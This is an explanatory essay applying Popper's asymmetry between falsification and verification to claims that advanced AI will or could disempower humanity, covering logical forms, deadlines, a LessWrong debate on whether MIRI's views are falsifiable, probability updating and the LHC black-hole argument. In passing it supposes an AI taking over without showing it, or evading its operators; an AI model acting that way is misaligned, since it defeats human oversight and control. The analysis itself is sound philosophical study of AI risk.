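# The logical form of AI risk claims: Popper's asymmetry between falsification and verification

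## What is Popper's asymmetry between falsification and verification?

Three claims recur in arguments about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The first is that an advanced AI will disempower humanity, meaning that humanity permanently loses control over its own future, whether or not it goes extinct. The second is only that an advanced AI could do this. The third is a conditional claim that if anyone builds superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) without solving alignment, disaster follows. Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour accord with what its makers or humanity intend. No such disaster has occurred, so nobody can cite one as evidence. But could any observation show that these claims are false, or does their form alone make them impossible to refute?

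Karl Popper (1902–1994), a Vienna-born philosopher of science who taught at the London School of Economics from 1946, gave the best-known general treatment of that question. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, first published in German in 1934, Popper (1959) argued that one counterexample refutes a universal law, but no number of favourable cases proves it. A single instance is enough to prove a bare claim of existence, while a failed search, however long, does not refute it.

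### "All", "some" and "not"

In logic "some" means "at least one", so that "some ravens are white" and "there is a white raven" come to the same thing. Negation connects "some" with "all". To deny that all ravens are black, one need not hold that no raven is black; a single raven of another colour, anywhere, is enough. The denial of "all ravens are black" is therefore "there is a raven that is not black". Deny that in its turn and the original comes back in a new dress: "there is no raven that is not black". The two versions are true in the same circumstances and false in the same circumstances. With F for "is a raven" and G for "is black", logicians write the equivalence as

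∀x (Fx → Gx) ≡ ¬∃x (Fx ∧ ¬Gx)

where ∀x stands for "for every x", ∃x for "there is an x such that", → for "if … then", ∧ for "and", and ¬ for "not".

"All F are G" does not imply that there are any F. Popper remarks in a footnote that "all swans are white" and "all swans are black" do not contradict each other. Together they imply only that there are no swans.

### Which "all" and which "some"

Popper distinguishes between strictly and numerically universal statements, which formal logic treats alike. A strictly universal statement concerns an unlimited number of individuals, at all places and times. His example is that the energy of a harmonic oscillator (a vibrating system, such as an idealised spring) never falls below a certain amount. A numerically universal statement concerns only a finite number of individuals, as in the claim that no human being now living on the earth is taller than,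 say, eight feet. Given enough time, somebody could measure everyone now alive and replace this claim with a finite list of reports about individual people. Popper therefore classes such statements as singular, his term for statements about particular finite regions of space and time. No list could replace the statement about oscillators, unless one assumes that the world is bounded in time and contains only finitely many of them. Popper did not think that argument could settle whether the laws of science are strictly universal, but he proposed to treat them so, as a convention that he found fruitful.

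The same distinction applies to words. "Planet", "dictator" and "H2O" are universal names, which can be defined without mentioning any particular thing, whereas "the earth", "Napoleon" and "the Atlantic" are individual names. Dates and map references count as individual names because they are measured from a particular origin, such as the year of Christ's birth or Greenwich. Some words can be either. "Mammal" is an individual concept if it means a race of animals on our planet, and a universal one if it means any physical body with certain properties. "Humanity" has the same ambiguity. Popper calls a statement pure if it contains only universal names. "All ravens are black" is then strictly universal and "there are white ravens" is purely existential, and neither is limited to a place or time. Adding "in Vienna" or "before 2050" to either statement would introduce an individual name, so it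 would no longer be pure.

Popper used the equivalence between "all" and "there is no" to rewrite the laws of nature. The law of the conservation of energy becomes "there is no perpetual motion machine". The hypothesis of the elementary electrical charge becomes "there is no electrical charge other than a multiple of the elementary charge". In this form laws resemble prohibitions, and Popper thought this explained why they can be refuted, since a law rules certain things out and finding one of them refutes it. In the book's opening chapter, *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, he adds that "the more they prohibit the more they say", meaning that laws carry more information the more they exclude.

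### Basic statements and potential falsifiers

Logic relates statements to other statements, so an observation must be expressed as a statement before it can refute a law. Popper called the kind of statement he wanted a "basic statement", which reports that an observable thing or event exists at a stated place and time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the pattern as "There is an X at Y". "There is a raven in region k" is a basic statement, but its negation, "There is no raven in region k", is not, because Popper required that the negation of a basic statement not be a basic statement.

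Popper adopted this odd-looking rule because of what a law entails by itself. "All swans are white" entails that if there is a swan at place k, there is a white swan at k. This conditional is true wherever there is no swan, so if such conditionals counted as evidence, almost every place in the universe would confirm the law. Those same places would also confirm "all swans are black". Popper therefore admitted as test statements only reports too strong for a law to entail without further information, and reports that something exists at a given place meet this condition.

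A negative finding can still be part of a basic statement when it is joined to a report that something exists. For example, the basic statement "there is a pointer at k" joined with "there is no pointer in motion at k" is equivalent to "there is a pointer at rest at k", which also reports that something exists at a place. In the same way, one can report a pond at k with no black swan on it.

In the chapter *Falsifiability*, Popper divides all conceivable basic statements, true or false, into those that a theory contradicts and those that it permits. The statements it contradicts are its potential falsifiers, and a theory is falsifiable if it has at least one. The theory implies nothing about the statements it permits, not even that they are true.

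### Deriving the asymmetry

A single true report can refute the law "all swans are white" by deduction. The basic statement "there is a black swan on the lake at k" implies that there is a black swan. A black swan is not white, so there is a swan that is not white, which is the negation of the law. So if the basic statement is true, the law is false.

In the other direction, a million reports of white swans at a million places do not entail L. All of the reports could be true while one black swan lives on a lake that nobody has visited, which would make L false. The same argument applies to any finite number of reports.

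The report b entails the purely existential statement E, "there is a black swan", by the step already used. To refute E, one would need reports that entail that no black swan has ever existed or ever will. But any finite set of reports, including reports of ponds without black swans, is consistent with a black swan on the unvisited lake, which would make E true. As Popper puts it, "We cannot search the whole world". He calls purely universal and purely existential statements "unilaterally decidable", since experience can settle each of them in only one way.

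Most tests of laws work through a prediction. In Popper's example, the law is that a thread breaks whenever it carries more than its characteristic weight. The particular facts, which he calls initial conditions, are that this thread's characteristic weight is one pound and that someone has hung two pounds on it. The prediction is that the thread will break. If it doesn't, we can apply *modus tollens*, the rule that if t implies p, and p is false, then t is false. Here t is the law together with both initial conditions, so at least one of the three is false, but logic alone can't tell us which. The law may be true, for example, and the thread stronger than labelled.

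Critics answered that the asymmetry was only a matter of wording. To falsify "all swans are white" is to verify "there is a swan that is not white", so one can describe any test either way. Popper (1983), in *Realism and the Aim of Science*, written mostly in the 1950s, accepted every premise of this objection as trivially true but denied that the conclusion followed. He observed that positive and negative numbers also mirror each other, yet only the positive ones have real square roots. His asymmetry holds between pure statements and finite sets of basic statements. Such a set falsifies a law if its members are true and one of them contradicts the law, but it cannot verify a law under any condition.

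Popper traced the asymmetry to a difference in logical strength. From "all things have the property P" one can derive "this thing has P", and from that "something has P", provided that at least one thing exists. Neither inference works in reverse. Observation reports have the form "this thing has P", so they can establish that something has P but not that all things do.

I think the objection does bring out something useful, namely that "all" and "some" are perfectly symmetrical as far as pure logic goes.

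Popper acknowledged in 1934 that universal and existential statements are constructed symmetrically, and that the asymmetry arises only from the decision to test them against reports of particular events. Anyone who wants to settle a claim about AI by observation has already made that decision.

### Five forms compared

Many statements are neither strictly universal nor purely existential. The table sets those two beside three other common forms.

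| Form | Example | Can finitely many basic statements verify it? | Can they falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictly universal | All swans are white | No | Yes: one report of a black swan |
| Purely existential | There is a black swan | Yes: one report of a black swan | No |
| Bounded existential | There is a black swan in this zoo today | Yes: one report from the zoo | Yes: a complete search of the zoo |
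| All-and-some | Every metal has a melting point | No | No, unless the claim limits the search for the "some" |
| Singular | The swan at place k is white | Yes | Yes |

The entry in the bounded row depends on the reports of ponds without black swans and on the premise that the searchers missed no pond. Popper classed any claim about a finite region as singular rather than giving bounded claims their own class, which is why the third and fifth rows agree.

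The "yes" for purely existential statements also depends on whether a finite observation can show that the thing has the property in question. Popper discusses the philosopher's stone, a substance that turns every base metal into gold. The claim that it exists begins with "there is", but it also contains an "every", so no finite run of successful transmutations would verify it. A perpetual motion machine raises the same difficulty, since it must go on emitting energy without ever absorbing any, and an inspector would have to watch it indefinitely. The claim "some advanced AI will disempower humanity" appears to belong in the second row, or in the third if it has a deadline. But a claim that the loss of control will be *lasting* covers all later times, so no finite observation would verify it.

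### What "falsifiable" does not mean

Popper called a theory falsifiable if some conceivable basic statement would contradict it. The term does not imply that the theory is shaky. The theory may be true, and nobody needs to have made the contradicting observation. "It will rain here tomorrow" is falsifiable even if it does rain, whereas "it will rain or not rain here tomorrow" is not, because no weather could contradict it. A theory also remains falsifiable after it has been shown to be false. Popper counted Bohr's 1913 model of the atom as an empirical hypothesis long after physicists had refuted it.

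Popper offered falsifiability as a criterion of demarcation, for separating empirical science from logic, mathematics and metaphysics. By this criterion, he called isolated existence claims "metaphysical". He did not offer it as a test of meaning. The Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers active in the 1920s and 1930s, had proposed that a sentence nobody could verify had no meaning. Readers repeatedly took Popper to be saying the same of sentences nobody could falsify, despite his objections. He wrote in a note to *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems* that falsifiability "draws a line inside meaningful language, not around it".

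Popper argued that a sentence can be meaningful without being falsifiable. If a sentence is meaningful, so is its negation. "All ravens are black" is meaningful and falsifiable. Its negation, "there is a raven that is not black", must therefore be meaningful too, even though it is not falsifiable.

An unfalsifiable statement can be true. For example, a black swan refutes "all swans are white" and so verifies "there is a swan that is not white", which is unfalsifiable. Refuting any law verifies an existence claim of this kind.

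### How firm are the basic statements?

The derivation above began with "if b is true", but Popper did not think anyone could be certain of b. He argued that even "here is a glass of water" goes beyond what a person sees at a given moment, because "glass" and "water" stand for things that behave in lawlike ways, and no single experience guarantees that behaviour. Investigators can always test a basic statement further by using some theory to deduce other basic statements from it and checking those. They stop when they reach a statement they can agree on, and they accept it for the time being.

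Popper compared this decision to a jury's verdict. A jury answers a question of fact under rules of procedure designed to find the truth, and the court then applies the law to its answer. But the jury's decision does not make the verdict true, and a higher court may overturn it. Popper also used the image of a building on piles driven into a swamp. The builders stop when the piles are firm enough to carry the structure, although they have not reached solid ground.

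Verifying an existence claim is no safer than falsifying a law, because both depend on accepting the same report. If we accept a report of a black swan, we refute "all swans are white" and verify "there is a black swan." If the bird later turns out to be a painted goose, we must withdraw both conclusions. The inferences are conclusive in the sense that they follow logically from the report, but the report itself can be wrong.

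Some critics concluded that the asymmetry collapses because falsification is uncertain too. Popper replied that they had confused two kinds of uncertainty. One is trivial and arises because people make mistakes, even in mathematical proofs. The other would remain even if everyone knew for certain that every observation report was true, because a finite number of reports can't establish a law.

In practice, Popper required more than a stray report before giving up a law. In *Falsifiability*, he requires a reproducible effect, one that others can check. The biologist J. H. Woodger asked him how often an effect must actually recur, and Popper answered that in some cases it need not recur even once. If someone reports a family of white ravens in the New York zoo, others can test the report by going there. If they find that the birds have died, they can question witnesses and examine documents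 before deciding whether to accept the report.

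## Can the claim that some AI will disempower humanity be refuted?

The existence claim, that some advanced AI will disempower humanity, fits the notation used above for ravens. Let A stand for "is an advanced AI" and D(x, t) for "x disempowers humanity at time t". The claim is then

∃x ∃t (Ax ∧ t > now ∧ D(x, t))

In words, at least one advanced AI will disempower humanity at some future time. Here x can be a single system or a group of systems acting together. The claim is hard to refute mainly because the formula sets no upper limit on t.

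### A perfect record of harmless systems

No record of the AIs built so far, however long, can refute the existence claim that some AI will disempower humanity. Suppose that by 2035 inspectors have accurately recorded every advanced AI ever built, a thousand in all, and have watched each one since it was first switched on. None has disempowered humanity. To refute the existence claim, this record would have to entail the universal claim that no AI will ever disempower humanity. It does not, because the record is logically consistent with a laboratory in 2036 switching on a 1,001st system that disempowers humanity.

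The inspectors also cannot rule out the thousand systems they have already watched, because an AI that has behaved well until 2035 may still behave badly in 2036. An ornithologist who has seen a black raven can move on to the next bird, since the raven will normally stay black. Even destroying every AI on earth would not refute the claim, because somebody could build another one later.

### Is the claim purely existential?

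Popper's purely existential statements contain no individual names. In arguments about AI, "humanity" is an individual name, since people mean the species that lives on this planet rather than any creatures with certain properties. Popper treated "the inhabitants of Paris" the same way because the phrase, though it covers many people, can't be defined without mentioning Paris. The claim that some AI will disempower humanity is therefore not purely existential.

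The claim that some AI will disempower humanity does not quite fit Popper's class of singular statements either, because those are limited in both space and time. In his example about the height of everyone now living on the earth, the word "now" fixes which people must be checked. The AI claim is limited in space, to the earth and wherever else humans may go, and people will presumably build only finitely many systems. But it has no time limit, such as "now" or "by 2040". Refuting it would not require searching all of space, but no search people could carry out would cover every system that might still be built.

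The claim that some AI will disempower humanity has a time limit, because an AI can disempower humanity only while humans exist. Suppose that an asteroid kills every human in the year 3000, and that no AI has disempowered humanity before then. The claim would be false. A conceivable finite set of reports would contradict it, provided that they completely covered human history up to the impact and the empty planet afterwards, so the claim is not strictly unfalsifiable in Popper's sense. But no human could ever read those reports, and as long as people exist, nothing they have observed contradicts the claim.

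Removing the name "humanity" from the claim removes even this limit. "Somewhere, at some time, an AI disempowers the species that built it" is purely existential, and the asteroid would not refute it, because it could still be true of a species in another galaxy. The dispute over AI risk, however, is about the claim that names humanity.

### What a deadline changes

Adding "before 2040" gives a bounded existence claim:

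∃x ∃t (Ax ∧ now < t < 2040 ∧ D(x, t))

If the claim is that some AI will disempower humanity before 2040, people can refute it by waiting until then. They do not need to check every year in between, because disempowerment means a *lasting* loss of control. If humanity lost control for good in 2033, it would still lack control on 1 January 2040. If people control their own future on that day, no lasting loss began earlier, so one report from that day refutes the claim.

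But investigators would have to agree on that report, and control is harder to observe than the colour of a swan. An AI might be able to take over without having shown it yet. People might also hand over control willingly and gradually, and two observers in 2040 could agree on every visible fact but disagree about whether humanity had lost anything. A deadline makes the claim refutable only if whoever makes the claim also specifies what would count as disempowerment.

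The dated claim entails the open-ended one, since an AI that disempowers humanity before 2040 disempowers humanity. The reverse does not hold, because if an AI first disempowered humanity in 2055, the open-ended claim would be true and the dated one false. By *modus tollens*, refuting the open-ended claim would therefore refute the dated one, but not vice versa.

The same goes for any other deadline. "Before 2030" entails "before 2040", which entails "before 2060", and all of them entail the claim without a date. If humanity is in control on 1 January 2040, that refutes every version with a deadline up to then, and no later version. Any disempowerment would have to happen on some date, so the open-ended claim is true exactly when at least one dated version is true. People can refute any dated version by staying in control until its deadline, but there is always a version with a later deadline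 that has not yet passed.

Suppose a forecaster predicts that AI will disempower humanity before 2040 and, when 2040 arrives with humans still in charge, changes the date to 2060. Her prediction was false, but her general claim that some AI will disempower humanity has not been refuted. Popper held that a statement has more content the more it prohibits. The dated prediction therefore had more content, because it ruled out humans being in charge in 2040, while the general claim rules out nothing that a living person could report.

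### The exchange on LessWrong

In 2024 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, published *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. The post set out MIRI's plans for persuading the public and policymakers. MIRI wanted major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI systems, because it believed that nothing less would stop misaligned systems smarter than humans from destroying humanity. Commenters argued at length about whether such a belief is falsifiable.

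Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, wrote that several people at MIRI seemed to put the chance of doom this century above 80% unless the world paused AI development, while he put it below 20%. He also complained that the theories of MIRI's researchers appeared unfalsifiable because they "rarely provide any novel predictions about what will happen before AI doom".

Both percentages are probabilities of disaster by the end of the century, so neither is a claim that the disaster will happen. If the century ended without one, that would not contradict a forecast of 80%, just as a dry day does not contradict an 80% chance of rain. It would still count against the forecaster, who gave that outcome a probability of 20%, while a rival who put the chance of disaster at 20% gave it 80%.

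Barnett's complaint was about predictions for the years before the disaster, not the logical form of the existence claim. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for forecasting AI progress, asked whether Barnett would say the same of him. Kokotajlo described his views as similar to MIRI's but less extreme. He thought literal extinction was less than 50% likely, but put the chance of something comparably bad above 50%. Barnett said he would not call these views unfalsifiable, because Kokotajlo had made detailed predictions about the next several years. Kokotajlo and MIRI both predicted a catastrophe, so the difference must have been in their other predictions.

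Popper said that only *isolated* existence claims are unfalsifiable. His example was hafnium, the element with atomic number 72. No failed search could have refuted the claim, taken alone, that such an element exists, and chemists looked for it without success until the physicist Niels Bohr deduced several of its properties from his theory of the atom. Chemists could then test the existence claim together with that theory.

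After talking with Barnett in person, Kokotajlo posted his own account of falsifiability. "Falsifiability is a symmetric two-place relation", he wrote, meaning that it holds between two rival theories. In his view, calling theory X unfalsifiable is shorthand for saying that X and some rival Y make the same predictions, which makes Y just as unfalsifiable as X. He thought critics should instead say that MIRI's theories and the more hopeful ones make the same predictions until it is basically too late.

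Martin Randall, another commenter, objected that falsifiability is not symmetric, comparing the theories "Jesus will come again" and "Jesus will not come again". If Jesus comes tomorrow, that confirms the first and falsifies the second. If he does not, Randall argued, neither theory gains or loses support. Over any finite period, only the prediction that he will not come can be falsified. The two theories have the same form as the existence claim about AI and the universal safety claim. "Jesus will come again" names an individual, as the existence claim names humanity, but this does not make either claim falsifiable, because neither gives a date.

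Kokotajlo replied that someone who expects Jesus to return presumably gives some probability to his returning tomorrow, while someone who does not expect it gives almost none. Each day without his return is therefore slight evidence against the belief, and after enough such days the belief has been falsified, "or close enough". He admitted that its probability would probably never reach zero, but he thought the same was true of respectable physics. The leading theories of cosmology allow a tiny probability for Boltzmann brains, which are observers formed by random fluctuations of matter. Such observers could have any experience, so no experience strictly contradicts those theories. Randall answered that cosmologists assume they are not Boltzmann brains, and that given this assumption, observations can contradict their theories.

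Randall concluded that the two of them were using different definitions of "falsifiable". He preferred the standard one, on which a theory is falsifiable if an empirical test could logically contradict it. Popper's definition is similar and does not require a rival theory. By this standard Randall was right, and a day on which no AI disempowers humanity does not contradict the prediction that some AI will.

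But Kokotajlo was right that people do not have to wait for a contradiction before they change their minds. The weak point in his reply is the word "presumably", because "Jesus will come again" does not imply any particular probability that he will come tomorrow. Believers have to get that probability from somewhere else, and they may disagree about it.

A commenter, TurnTrout, had argued earlier in the thread that MIRI's view must have been falsifiable. MIRI seemed to have grown more confident of disaster over the years, and if observations had caused this increase, different observations would have reduced its confidence. His argument relies on the rule that your current probability must equal the average of the probabilities you expect to hold after seeing the evidence, weighted by how likely you think each result is. Suppose you give disaster a probability of 20%, and you think there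 is an even chance that some test will raise it to 30%. If the test does not raise it, you must lower it to 10% so that the two possible results average to 20%.

Another commenter pointed out that mathematicians become convinced of things without observing anything, and TurnTrout agreed that his argument applied only to confidence that comes from empirical evidence. The argument also shows only that some observation could have lowered MIRI's confidence, which is less than Popper's criterion requires.

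### Quiet years in numbers

Suppose somebody gives a 20% probability to an AI disempowering humanity within the next 20 years, spread evenly at one percentage point per year, and 80% to no such event in that period. If ten years pass without the event, the ten points for those years are ruled out. That leaves ten points for the next ten years and 80 for no event, which makes 90 in all. The new probability is therefore 10/90, or about 11%.

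In general, if p is the original probability and q is the part of it that belonged to the years now past, then

P(event | quiet so far) = (p − q) / (1 − q)

After 19 quiet years the probability is about 1.2%. After 20 it is zero, because the deadline has passed.

A single day without the event lowers the 20% probability by about two thousandths of a percentage point, whereas the event would raise it to 100%. Randall's asymmetry therefore remains in Kokotajlo's approach, as a difference in the size of the two changes.

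The danger in the near future rises slightly even as the figure falls. At the start, the chance of the event in the next ten years was 10%. After ten years without the event, the chance for the following ten years is 11%, because all of the remaining probability now falls within that decade.

All of these results depend on the assumption that she spread the 20% probability evenly over 20 years.

| How she spreads the 20% | Probability after ten quiet years |
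|---|---|
| Evenly over 20 years | 11.1% |
| Evenly over 100 years | 18.4% |
| All of it in years 11 to 20 | 20% |
| All of it in years 1 to 10 | 0% |

If a person gives a 20% probability to "an AI will disempower humanity at some time" and says nothing more, her probability after ten years without this happening could be anything from 0% to 20%. The passing of those years cannot by itself raise it, but the open-ended claim does not determine how far they should lower it. Popper held that evidence cannot lower the probability of a purely existential claim, which has no deadline.

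The third row of the table is probably closest to MIRI's position. MIRI expects the disaster to come from systems smarter than humans, so on its view a disaster is unlikely before anyone builds such a system, and quiet years until then are little evidence either way. Kokotajlo's remark that the rival theories make the same predictions until it is basically too late fits this row. His argument that each quiet day counts slightly against the belief fits the first two rows, where the event could come on any day.

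A commenter who disagreed with Barnett gave the example of a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute. Nobody can predict when it will decay, but one can be very certain that it will have decayed after an hour. That certainty comes from the half-life, which puts the chance of the atom surviving for an hour at 1 in 2⁶⁰, or roughly one in a billion billion. If it did survive, a physicist would conclude that its half-life was not really one minute, but its survival would not refute the open-ended prediction that it will eventually decay.

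This also shows that Kokotajlo's "enough quiet days" will not persuade everyone. If a person is certain that the yearly risk will stay at 1% for as long as the world lasts, she is also certain that the disaster will come eventually, and no number of quiet years will change that. Quiet years can lower her probability only if she allows that the risk might be smaller than she thinks, or might fall. Barnett accepted that an end state is sometimes easier to predict than the steps leading to it. In chemistry, he said, there are strong empirical and theoretical reasons to expect a reaction to reach equilibrium, but he had not seen a compelling argument of that kind about AI.

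### If nobody is left to check

People who survived an AI takeover could record the instance that verifies the existence claim, but no human could do so if the AI systems killed everyone.

Popper's criterion does not require a survivor, because verification in his sense is a relation between statements. The report "an AI killed the last human being at place k" entails that some AI disempowered humanity, whether or not anyone is alive to write it. Popper did require that a basic statement describe an observable event, but not that anyone actually observe it. He was willing to replace "observable event" with "an event involving position and movement of macroscopic physical bodies", and he added that the requirement could only refer to observers who were suitably placed in space and time. A visitor from another planet who arrived soon enough would be suitably placed. Similarly, palaeontologists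 establish that a species died out even though none of its members recorded the extinction.

A prediction of extinction therefore doesn't become untestable in Popper's sense just because nobody would be alive to see it come true. If it did, extinction by AI could not falsify the universal safety claim, even though it would plainly contradict that claim.

Human extinction would in one respect verify the claim more firmly than a loss of control that people survived. Survivors could not be sure that the loss was permanent, since they or their descendants might regain control. Extinction would settle that question, unless somebody recreated the species, but no humans would be left to observe it.

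But the lack of survivors does matter to the practical side of Popper's account of testing, in which a test ends when investigators agree to accept a basic statement. After extinction, nobody can accept a statement reporting it, give up the universal safety claim or change a policy in response. MIRI made a related point in explaining why it was not building demonstrations of frightening AI capabilities. It thought that the capabilities that worried it most could not really be demonstrated, and that "by the time they can, it will be too late".

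It also follows that every human who checks whether humanity has gone extinct will find that it has not. Survival is still some evidence against a prediction of extinction, even though nobody could have observed anything else. If a person was 90% sure that AI would kill everyone by last year, and she is still alive, she has good reason to think she was overconfident.

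## What changes when the claim says only that an AI could do so?

The possibility claim, that some advanced AI could disempower humanity, is weaker than the claim that one will. Whatever happens could happen, but plenty of things that could happen never do. With ◇ for "it is possible that", the claim is

◇∃x ∃t (Ax ∧ t > now ∧ D(x, t))

The weaker claim is harder to refute. The asteroid in the year 3000 would make the existence claim false, but it would not refute the possibility claim, because an AI might have been able to take over without ever doing so. Anyone who denies the possibility claim has to hold that no AI *can* disempower humanity, which is a stronger claim than that none ever will. How much stronger depends on what "could" means.

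### Four senses of "could"

A speaker who says that an AI could disempower humanity may mean only that the idea contains no contradiction. She may instead mean that the laws of nature permit it, that people could at some point build such an AI, or that nothing people now know rules it out.

| Sense of "could" | What would establish it | What would rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| Logical: the claim contains no contradiction | A consistent description of the event | A contradiction derived from the claim |
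| Physical: the laws of nature permit it | An actual case, or a demonstration that the laws allow it | A law that forbids it |
| Technological: people could build it | A working system, or a plan whose every step engineers can carry out | A law that forbids it, or a proof that it needs more time, energy or computing power than people could ever command |
| Live prospect: nothing people know excludes it | A check against existing knowledge that finds no conflict | A known fact or well-tested law that conflicts with it |

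A rocket that travels faster than light is logically possible but physically impossible. A solid steel ball the size of the moon breaks no law of nature, but it is technologically impossible because nobody could make one. Anything people could build must be physically possible, and anything physically possible must be logically possible, so an argument that rules out physical possibility also rules out technological possibility.

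Live prospects don't fit into this order, because they depend on what people know. An inventor in 1600 who hoped to build a perpetual motion machine was pursuing a live prospect, because no one could yet tell that the machine was physically impossible.

Two people can easily argue past each other about what "could" means. In a 2017 blog post, the mathematician Olle Häggström described such a dispute with two Gothenburg colleagues, Shalom Lappin and Devdatt Dubhashi, who thought worries about superintelligence were a distraction. As he understood them, all three agreed that superintelligence was physically possible. Intelligence comes from physical processes in the brain, and evolution is unlikely to have found the most intelligent possible arrangement of matter. They disagreed about whether human technology could produce superintelligence by 2100. When Häggström offered evidence that it could,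 his colleagues replied that he had shown "mere logical possibility".

Their agreement covers only whether a superintelligence could exist. Whether it could also take control from humanity is a separate question, and all four senses apply there too.

### Popper on natural necessity

Calling something physically impossible means that a law of nature forbids it, so a law must be more than a universal statement that happens to be true. The philosopher William Kneale raised this objection against Popper, who largely accepted it in an appendix to the 1959 edition of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*.

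Popper's example is the moa, a huge extinct bird from New Zealand. Suppose that moas never lived anywhere else in the universe, and that a virus killed every one of them before it was fifty. Then "all moas die before reaching the age of fifty" is true and strictly universal, but it is not a law of nature, because a healthy moa could easily have reached sixty.

Popper proposed that a statement is naturally necessary if it is true in every world with our laws, including those with different initial conditions, such as different masses of the planets or distances from the sun. The moa statement fails this test because it is false in a world with the same laws but no virus. On the same account, an event is physically possible if it happens in at least one world with our laws, even if it never happens in ours.

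Claims that AI is safe can resemble the moa statement. Suppose no AI ever takes over because people always notice the danger in time and switch the system off. "No AI ever disempowers humanity" would then be true, but it might be false in a world with the same laws of nature and less careful people.

Nobody can verify that a statement is naturally necessary because, as Popper pointed out, one would have to search our own world and all the other worlds for counterexamples. But one can show that a supposed law is *not* necessary by finding conditions under which it fails. He concluded that we should test a principle that declares certain events impossible by trying to bring those events about. Testing "no AI can disempower humanity" this way would mean trying to build an AI that does, and nobody should want that experiment to succeed. Researchers can try to produce parts of the event, such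 as an AI that evades its operators, but what those trials would establish is a separate question.

Popper admitted that his definition has a weakness. It already relies on the idea of a law, because the worlds that differ from ours only in their initial conditions are those with the same laws. *Popperova Moa* (1998) also disputes his example, arguing that the virus is not an initial condition in the relevant sense and that the statement about moas can count as naturally necessary.

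Some philosophers reject natural necessity altogether. On the regularity theory, laws of nature are just true universal statements that mention no particular things or places. George Molnar objected in 1969 that every unrestricted existence claim would then be either true or physically impossible. For example, if "there is, somewhere and at some time, a river of Coca-Cola" is false, then "there is never a river of Coca-Cola anywhere" is a true universal statement. The regularity theory must count that statement as a law, which makes the river physically impossible.

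Swartz, in *Regularity attacked / Necessitarianism defended*, accepts that a kind of event that never occurs is physically impossible. He thinks people find this odd only because they read too much into "impossible", which he uses to mean that the thing never occurs. On his view, "will" and "could" are equivalent in purely existential claims. If no AI anywhere in the universe ever disempowers the species that built it, then it is physically impossible for an AI to disempower humanity.

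Even on that view, nobody could know that the event was impossible without knowing the whole history of the universe. People who say that an AI could disempower humanity also plainly mean more than that some AI does so somewhere, and Popper's account captures the extra meaning better.

### Showing that something is possible

One actual case proves that something is physically possible, because whatever happens in our world is consistent with its laws. If people built the system, the case also proves that people could build it. But an actual case of disempowerment would be the disaster itself, so establishing the possibility in advance requires another method.

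One method is to show that accepted theories allow the event. In *Physical, Empirical, and Conditional Inductive Possibility*, Gyenis (2025) gives a definition that philosophers of physics often use, under which a world is physically possible according to a theory if it is consistent with that theory's laws. This requirement is weak because, as Gyenis notes, most physical theories allow a world with nothing in it. We therefore learn very little about an AI takeover from the fact that it is consistent with the equations of physics.

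Another method is to argue from similar things. *Inductive Knowability of the Modal* (Roca-Royes, 2023) argues that we can learn what a concrete object could do by induction from what similar objects have done. I can know that this vase could break because others like it have broken. Roca-Royes accepts that the method has limits. A superintelligent AI is a hard case for it because nobody has observed one. The nearest comparison may be humans, who came to control the fate of many other species largely through intelligence. How much that supports the claim about AI depends on how similar one takes the two cases to be.

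### Refuting a possibility with a law

A possibility claim can be refuted by showing that a law of nature rules it out. The law of conservation of energy forbids a machine that does work forever without taking in energy, so no such machine is physically possible, and physicists can reject perpetual motion machines without inspecting each one. The refutation has to come from a law rather than a basic statement, because a report of what did happen never contradicts a claim about what could have happened.

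Physicists have tested the law of conservation of energy on falling stones, batteries and chemical reactions, and the results in these undisputed cases are evidence against a perpetual motion machine. Citing the law against the machine is therefore not circular, even though Popper rewrote the law as "there is no perpetual motion machine".

The universal safety claim, "no AI will ever disempower humanity", contradicts the existence claim about AI but can't refute it. A refutation needs a theory that people can test without first settling the disputed case. The safety claim has no consequences for anything except AI takeovers, so tests elsewhere can't support it.

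The philosopher J. O. Wisdom defended this kind of argument in *The refutability of 'irrefutable' laws* (1962). Oseroff's *The return of a demarcation problem* reports Wisdom's view that a statement no observation contradicts may still contradict a theory that observation supports. Wisdom later called such statements "theory-refutable", as opposed to "observation-refutable". Oseroff's example is the claim that some planet's orbit is an epicycloid, a looping curve traced by a point on a circle rolling around another circle. No search could refute the claim, but if astronomical theory implies that all planets move in ellipses, the theory refutes it.

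Wisdom also thought that nobody can tell in advance that a statement is irrefutable, because finding a way to test it may take "considerable inspiration". The ancient Greek theory of atoms looked untestable for two thousand years, until scientists added enough assumptions to draw predictions from it.

A scientific law can refute a claim that something is possible, but the refutation holds only as long as the law does. If somebody produced a perpetual motion machine that survived every check, physicists would have to give up the law that rules such machines out.

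Popper proposed testing existence claims by making them part of a larger theory, as chemists did with hafnium. A failed prediction then refutes the combination of theory and existence claim, though not necessarily the existence claim itself. The same holds for possibility claims. Someone might combine "an AI could disempower humanity" with a theory of how AI systems acquire skills and goals, and derive predictions about the next few years. If the predictions failed, she would have to change something, but she could give up the theory and keep the possibility claim.

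### Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

In 2008 physicists used both theory and observation to argue against a claim that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) could destroy the earth. The LHC, a particle accelerator at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, was about to start work. According to some speculative theories, in which space has extra dimensions, its collisions might produce microscopic black holes. Some people feared that such a black hole could sink into the earth and swallow it.

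The standard answer was that the black holes would vanish almost at once. Stephen Hawking had calculated that black holes give off radiation and evaporate, and for one this small the natural timescale is about 10⁻²⁷ seconds. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, added a more general argument from quantum mechanics. A heavy object decays into lighter ones unless some conservation law prevents it, and no such law applies to these black holes. But nobody had observed Hawking's radiation. *Black Holes at the LHC* (2008), a review of the physics, describes the collider as the first chance to check it. So Giddings and Mangano then supposed that all these arguments were wrong and the black holes were stable.

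They then turned to cosmic rays, particles from space that strike the earth with far more energy than the LHC can produce. If such collisions make dangerous black holes, they have been doing so for billions of years, and the earth has survived. This argument has a gap, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray moves extremely fast and might fly straight through the earth if it has no electric charge, whereas one made at the collider might be slow enough to stay.

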